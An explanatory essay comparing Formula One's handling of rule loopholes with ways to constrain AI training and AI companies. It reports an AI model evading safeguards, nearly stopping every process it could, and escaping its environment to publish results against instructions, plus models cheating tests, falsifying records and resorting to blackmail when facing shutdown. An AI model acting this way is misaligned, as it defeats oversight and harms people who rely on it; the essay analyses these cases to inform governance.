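OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example. OpenAI let a limited group of its staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods, and monitored what it did. The model kept trying to get around restrictions that had made earlier models stop, and the existing tests hadn't predicted this behavior. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows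 a whole session and can interrupt it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed as low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it failed only because it timed out. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

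OpenAI couldn't fully undo one of its model's actions, even though it responded quickly. It had told the model to post the results of an experiment only on the company's internal chat. But the experiment was based on a public contest that asked for submissions on GitHub, and after an hour the model found a way out of its closed environment and posted the results there. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. The harm was trivial because the method was a faster way to train a small language model. If it had been a method for making a dangerous virus, OpenAI would have noticed just as quickly but still couldn't have taken it back.

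Repairing loopholes after they are found is a much weaker safeguard than in Formula One when an AI system runs a public agency based on its published statistics, since the harm may not show up in those statistics. It is also weak for systems that control essential services, if a failure could spread faster than people can take over. The same is true for dangerous models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

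The case for worrying about these uses rests partly on observation, since models have cheated on tests, falsified records and published what they were told to keep private. But nobody has observed the slow loss of control in Christiano's first scenario or the unrecoverable collapse in his second. Both remain arguments about what more capable systems might do. Waiting for an observed case would be reasonable if people could repair the fault afterward, but not if the fault would end their ability to repair anything.

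## Which racing methods can be used to constrain AI?

A patch comes too late if a loophole has already done permanent harm, but Formula One has other methods. It searches draft rules for loopholes before issuing them, bans parts based on their effects, limits the resources teams can put into development, and punishes teams that break the rules. Each method works in racing because of a condition that may not hold for AI.

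### Attacking the draft

Ross Brawn, who had won with the double diffuser in 2009, later led the group that had to keep similar loopholes out of the 2022 rules. In his account, relayed in GPFans' *F1 reveal "rule-busting phase" to combat loopholes with 2022 cars*, the group designed rules to remove a known problem, then studied which areas of the car still left teams room to develop. It also had a "rule-busting phase", in which its own members tried to find loopholes in the draft. Brawn did not expect another double diffuser, but he pointed out that nobody had expected the first one, and he did not claim that the group had found every loophole.

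This method needs testers about as good as the people who will later search the rule for loopholes, and a test setting that resembles the real one. The FIA struggles to find such testers because the best ones work for the teams and would keep their best discoveries to themselves, as Brawn did in 2009. An AI developer can do better by training a trial copy of a model on the draft score, reading the answers that score highest and correcting the score before the real training begins.

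A realistic test setting is harder to build for a law. In *LegalSim*, Badhe (2025) tried to build one for court procedure. Two AI agents play plaintiff and defendant, and each picks from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, asking for sanctions or offering to settle. A program applies the procedural rules, which can temporarily block certain moves. For instance, filing for bankruptcy freezes most of the case. A simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions with set probabilities.

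Badhe compared four kinds of agent and gave each an exploit score. The score rises when an agent makes the case expensive and burdensome for its opponent, or presses for a settlement despite a weak case. It falls when the judge sanctions the agent. The win rate counts a settlement as half a win.

| Agent | Win rate | Exploit score, lenient judge | Exploit score, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 74% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
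| Learned choice of tactic, with GPT-4o choosing the move | 57% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43% | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Handwritten rules | 25% | 23.2 | 25.1 |

In one recorded case, an agent made repeated, moderate requests for documents and mixed them with settlement offers. The requests raised the opponent's costs but were never large enough to draw a sanction. Each move was legal, so a rule-writer who checks one move at a time would miss the problem.

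However, the highest exploit scores in the table belong to the handwritten rules, which learned nothing and usually lost. The score therefore measures how much trouble an agent causes, not how good it is at finding loopholes. Badhe flags any case that scores 0.6 or more. If both sides have equal fees and an equal burden of 10 units, the cost and burden terms alone come to 0.35 + 0.25 × 10/11, or about 0.58, so quite ordinary litigation could be flagged.

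Badhe acknowledges that the simulated rules are coarse, that the judge never adapts, and that nobody has compared the results with real cases. The simulation also allows only 13 moves, so it can't find a loophole that needs any other move. FunSearch, for example, altered the stored answer in the computer's memory, a move nobody would have thought to list.

This method carries over well to training scores, because developers can test a score in the same environment they will use for training. A simulated court can show that a rule has a weakness, but failing to find one is weak evidence of how the rule will fare in a real court.

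### Banning what a thing does

When the FIA banned any component that "functions to increase" the compression ratio, it moved from what legal theorists call a rule toward a standard. A rule gives a specific test that anyone can apply, while a standard states the aim and requires someone to judge each case. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's contrast between "Speed Limit 55" and "drive safely". Some people drive safely at 60 miles per hour and others dangerously at 50, so the speed limit prohibits some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving. But drivers know what it requires, and a police officer can enforce it with a radar gun.

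The article uses "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. In 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, so they were never technically in orbit. The two countries didn't agree on better wording until 1979.

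The article recommends avoiding proxies where possible, stating the purpose in the text, reviewing rules regularly and updating them fast. American antitrust law largely avoids proxies by declaring contracts in restraint of trade illegal. The article concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether statements of purpose work. US export controls on advanced AI chips combined a precise rule with an openly stated purpose. After the United States restricted sales to China in 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to fit the limits and sold them there. A year later the government banned those chips too, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the new line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

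Standards leave people less certain about what is allowed. An American computer crime law forbids access "without authorization". Read literally, it could make a criminal of anyone who shares a password with a spouse. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service before the courts narrowed the law. Racing engineers object to vague rules for the same reason, since a team may spend months on a part that the stewards then reject.

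A model in training loses nothing when a grader rejects an answer, so vague rules cause fewer problems in training than in racing. After release, they cause problems for users, because a model that follows a vague instruction to avoid harm may refuse reasonable requests, or accept a request one day and refuse it the next.

The greater difficulty is finding a judge that the optimizer can't fool. In racing, the stewards hear a few cases a year and inspectors can dismantle the part. In AI training, the judge is often another model, and the optimizer gets a vast number of attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one exploit in 1,000. Stewards who hear ten such cases a year would make that mistake about once a century. A training run with a million attempted exploits would get about 1,000 of them approved, and training would then make those exploits more common. A sensible developer would therefore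 combine a program that enforces narrow rules, such as a ban on editing the test files, with a judge model that checks whether the answer does what the user wanted.

Training on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is meant to get the model to apply the standard itself, so that less depends on catching violations afterward. Kutasov and colleagues did this by giving the model texts to imitate, which leaves it no score to exploit. But a developer still needs a good judge for any part of training that uses a score.

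### Limiting the search

A team that lacks the time or money to look for a loophole is less likely to find one. Formula One's cost cap, which began at $145 million in 2021, covers most spending on the car but excludes some items, such as drivers' pay. Teams also get a fixed allowance of wind tunnel runs and computer simulations, which is smaller for more successful teams. Under the scale that began in 2022, the champions got 70% of a standard allowance and the team in tenth place got 115%. From 2022 to 2025, the FIA also froze engine designs, allowing changes for reliability but not for speed.

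These limits work only if the FIA can count the resource and teams can't get more of it elsewhere. The suspected way around the cost cap is to borrow staff from divisions that work on other things, such as yachts and bicycles, and whose pay falls outside the cap. Noble (2026), in *FIA imposes draconian rules on teams to stop cost cap exploitation*, reports that nobody ever proved this but that the FIA has tried to stop it three times:

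- In 2023, it required teams to count under the cap any intellectual property that such a division passed to the racing team.
- It later required them to count the full salary of anyone who contributed to the racing team, because some had counted only a share.
- In October 2026, it approved 12 pages of rules for 2027 that separate the two groups of staff and their computer systems.

Under the new rules, factories must have restricted areas with electronic locks, and teams must keep the entry records for three years. Formula One staff and staff on other projects may use the same wind tunnel, but not at the same time. They can share a canteen as long as nobody does their main work there. Anyone moving to the Formula One side must first spend three months working for neither group. Several teams resisted these rules. Money is easy to count, but the cap also depends on a definition of Formula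 One work, and an aerodynamicist on another project can still help the racing team through informal conversation.

AI developers can limit a model's search too. The simplest way is early stopping, or ending training before the model has pushed its score as high as it can. In the earlier example with four quantities, the best time to stop was when all four reached 5. But the proxy score was still rising then, so the developer needs another measure to know when to stop.

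A developer can also penalize the model for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

average score − *β* × drift,

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty and drift measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The solution is known exactly. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(score/*β*).

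Suppose the starting model produces a certain exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit scores ten points more than every other answer.

| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | Share of answers that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% |

A strong penalty nearly eliminates the exploit, but it would also nearly eliminate an excellent honest answer that was just as rare and scored just as well. An engine freeze has the same drawback, since it stops honest improvements along with tricks. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty can fail completely when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an enormous average score from a few rare answers while hardly drifting from its original behavior. In SocioHack, keeping the model close to its original behavior did little to reduce the loopholes it found.

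Early stopping and drift penalties constrain models. The developer runs the training and can count every step, so a model can't do uncounted work, as a racing team might through a yacht division, unless it can reach computers outside its environment.

Other proposals constrain companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. After training a new leading model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the delay could grow. Somewhat like Formula One's winter break, the wait would give a company time to test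 the new model before using it to speed up work on the next.

The waiting period may not gain much time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly weaker. This explanation doesn't depend on the forecast, though the exact numbers do, and nobody can check the forecast yet. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver ought to stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to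 85.

The wait would also need an equivalent of the canteen rule. If a company may use a new model to write other software but not for AI research, someone has to decide whether writing a tool that its researchers happen to find useful counts as research.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies would agree not to let their models' perplexity fall below a certain level until they were better able to understand and monitor the models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It equals e^*L*, where *L* is the average of −ln(*p*) and *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

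Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the underlying measure an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit, partly because companies could easily game it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text with a Z in it.

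A less obvious version would cut the probability of one correct word in every 100 by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This would add 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to *L* and raise perplexity by about 11%, though the model may be just as capable. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit would need auditors who can read a company's training methods and data.

Kaplan also objects that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that perplexity measures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A limit could therefore push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which produces reward hacking. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that openly available models at a fixed perplexity still improve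 about half as fast as the best openly available models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

Larsen and colleagues still support the idea. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard over time, as the FIA has done with its cost cap. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress could jump if someone lifted or broke the limit.

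An older limit on computing power shows how quickly such a measure can go out of date. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that in 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It had to keep raising the threshold as ordinary computers improved, reaching 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could outperform most supercomputers by linking many unrestricted machines together, but the government kept this kind of limit until 2006.

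### Punishing offenders

A penalty deters someone who expects to receive it and wants to avoid it. If a trick is worth *G*, the chance of getting caught is *p* and the penalty is worth *F*, the trick is worthwhile only when *G* is greater than *p* × *F*. Racing teams can make this calculation, and they will still exist when the penalty is imposed. Red Bull exceeded the 2021 cost cap, and in 2022 the FIA fined it $7 million and cut its aerodynamic testing by 10% for a year. The testing cut is the more interesting penalty because it reduces the team's means of finding its next advantage. Even so, teams keep breaching the cap rules. *FIA confirms Williams and Alpine cost cap breaches following 2025 review* (Persad, 2026) reports that Williams committed a minor overspend and a procedural breach, and that Alpine committed a procedural breach.

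In training, the closest equivalent to a fine is a low score. Training makes the penalized behavior less likely, even if the model doesn't expect or fear the penalty. But it can penalize only what the grader detects. If two exploits bring the same reward, and the grader always catches the first but never the second, a penalty of any size will remove the first and leave the second as the model's best option. This may be why multiplying the penalties in SocioHack hardly changed the share of historical loopholes the model found.

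The published averages from LegalSim don't support Badhe's claim that stricter sanctions reliably lowered exploit scores. The average score was 24.6 with the judge least inclined to impose sanctions and 25.7 with the judge most inclined, and the uncertainty around both was much larger than the difference.

The design of the agents may explain it. Neither the handwritten rules nor GPT-4o could learn from a sanction, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning had finished its training. Its training had also rewarded each unit of burden on the opponent 20 times as heavily as it penalized a unit of the agent's own costs, and a racing team with those priorities would be hard to deter too.

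After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, and it has no money to lose. The closest thing to disqualification is for the developer to withdraw or retrain the model. That threat would deter the model only if it expected to be caught and cared what happened to it after the current task. Developers have good reason not to want a model that cares about its own future, because it would also have a motive to hide its misconduct or resist correction. In the invented dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues used, a model facing shutdown sometimes resorted to blackmail, so a threat meant to deter misconduct can instead provoke it.

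Companies are much better targets for penalties. They own assets, expect to stay in business and employ people who can go to prison. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. That standard would prevent a company from escaping responsibility by finding a gap in the rules. Amodei doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because "the incentives do not line up". One reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little incentive to avoid a disaster that would cost far more.

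### Can other regulators copy the FIA?

Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that financial regulators could learn from Formula One. The FIA sets detailed rules, enforces them quickly and decides which kinds of innovation it wants. For example, it bans electronic driver aids but requires fully sustainable fuel in 2026. Chatham House suggests that financial regulators could collect far more data from banks with AI, impose more varied penalties faster and with fewer grounds for appeal, and be more willing to block innovations of doubtful value, such as stablecoins (digital currencies that track the value of something else, usually the dollar). It concedes that regulators already do some of this, and that international competition, lobbying and a lack of resources hold them back.

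It makes enforcement in racing sound a little better than it is. Stewards impose some penalties during a race, but the FIA took until November 2026 to confirm the 2025 spending breaches and never reached a verdict on Ferrari's 2019 engine.

Data collection would partly work for AI, because a regulator could demand a company's records of what its models do. But Chatham House's assumption that more data will make illegal practices and excessive risks easier to identify fits banks better than AI. An examiner can learn what a bank's loans and trades mean, but nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights. Faster penalties would work on AI companies for the same reasons they work on teams and banks, but they wouldn't affect the models.

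The FIA's control over its competitors is harder to reproduce. A team that dislikes the rules has no comparable championship to move to, and the FIA can exclude any car that breaks them. A government can regulate the companies in its own territory, but a developer elsewhere can carry on, and people can copy a downloadable model across any border. Chatham House lists international competition among the obstacles for finance, and it is at least as serious for AI.

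Chatham House also assumes that a regulator can separate the innovations it wants from those it doesn't. The FIA can ban a driver aid and leave the rest of the car alone, and a financial regulator could block stablecoins while encouraging banks to improve their cybersecurity. In AI, the useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help a bank repair them or a thief break in, so a regulator that wanted only the repairs would have to control who uses the model and for what.
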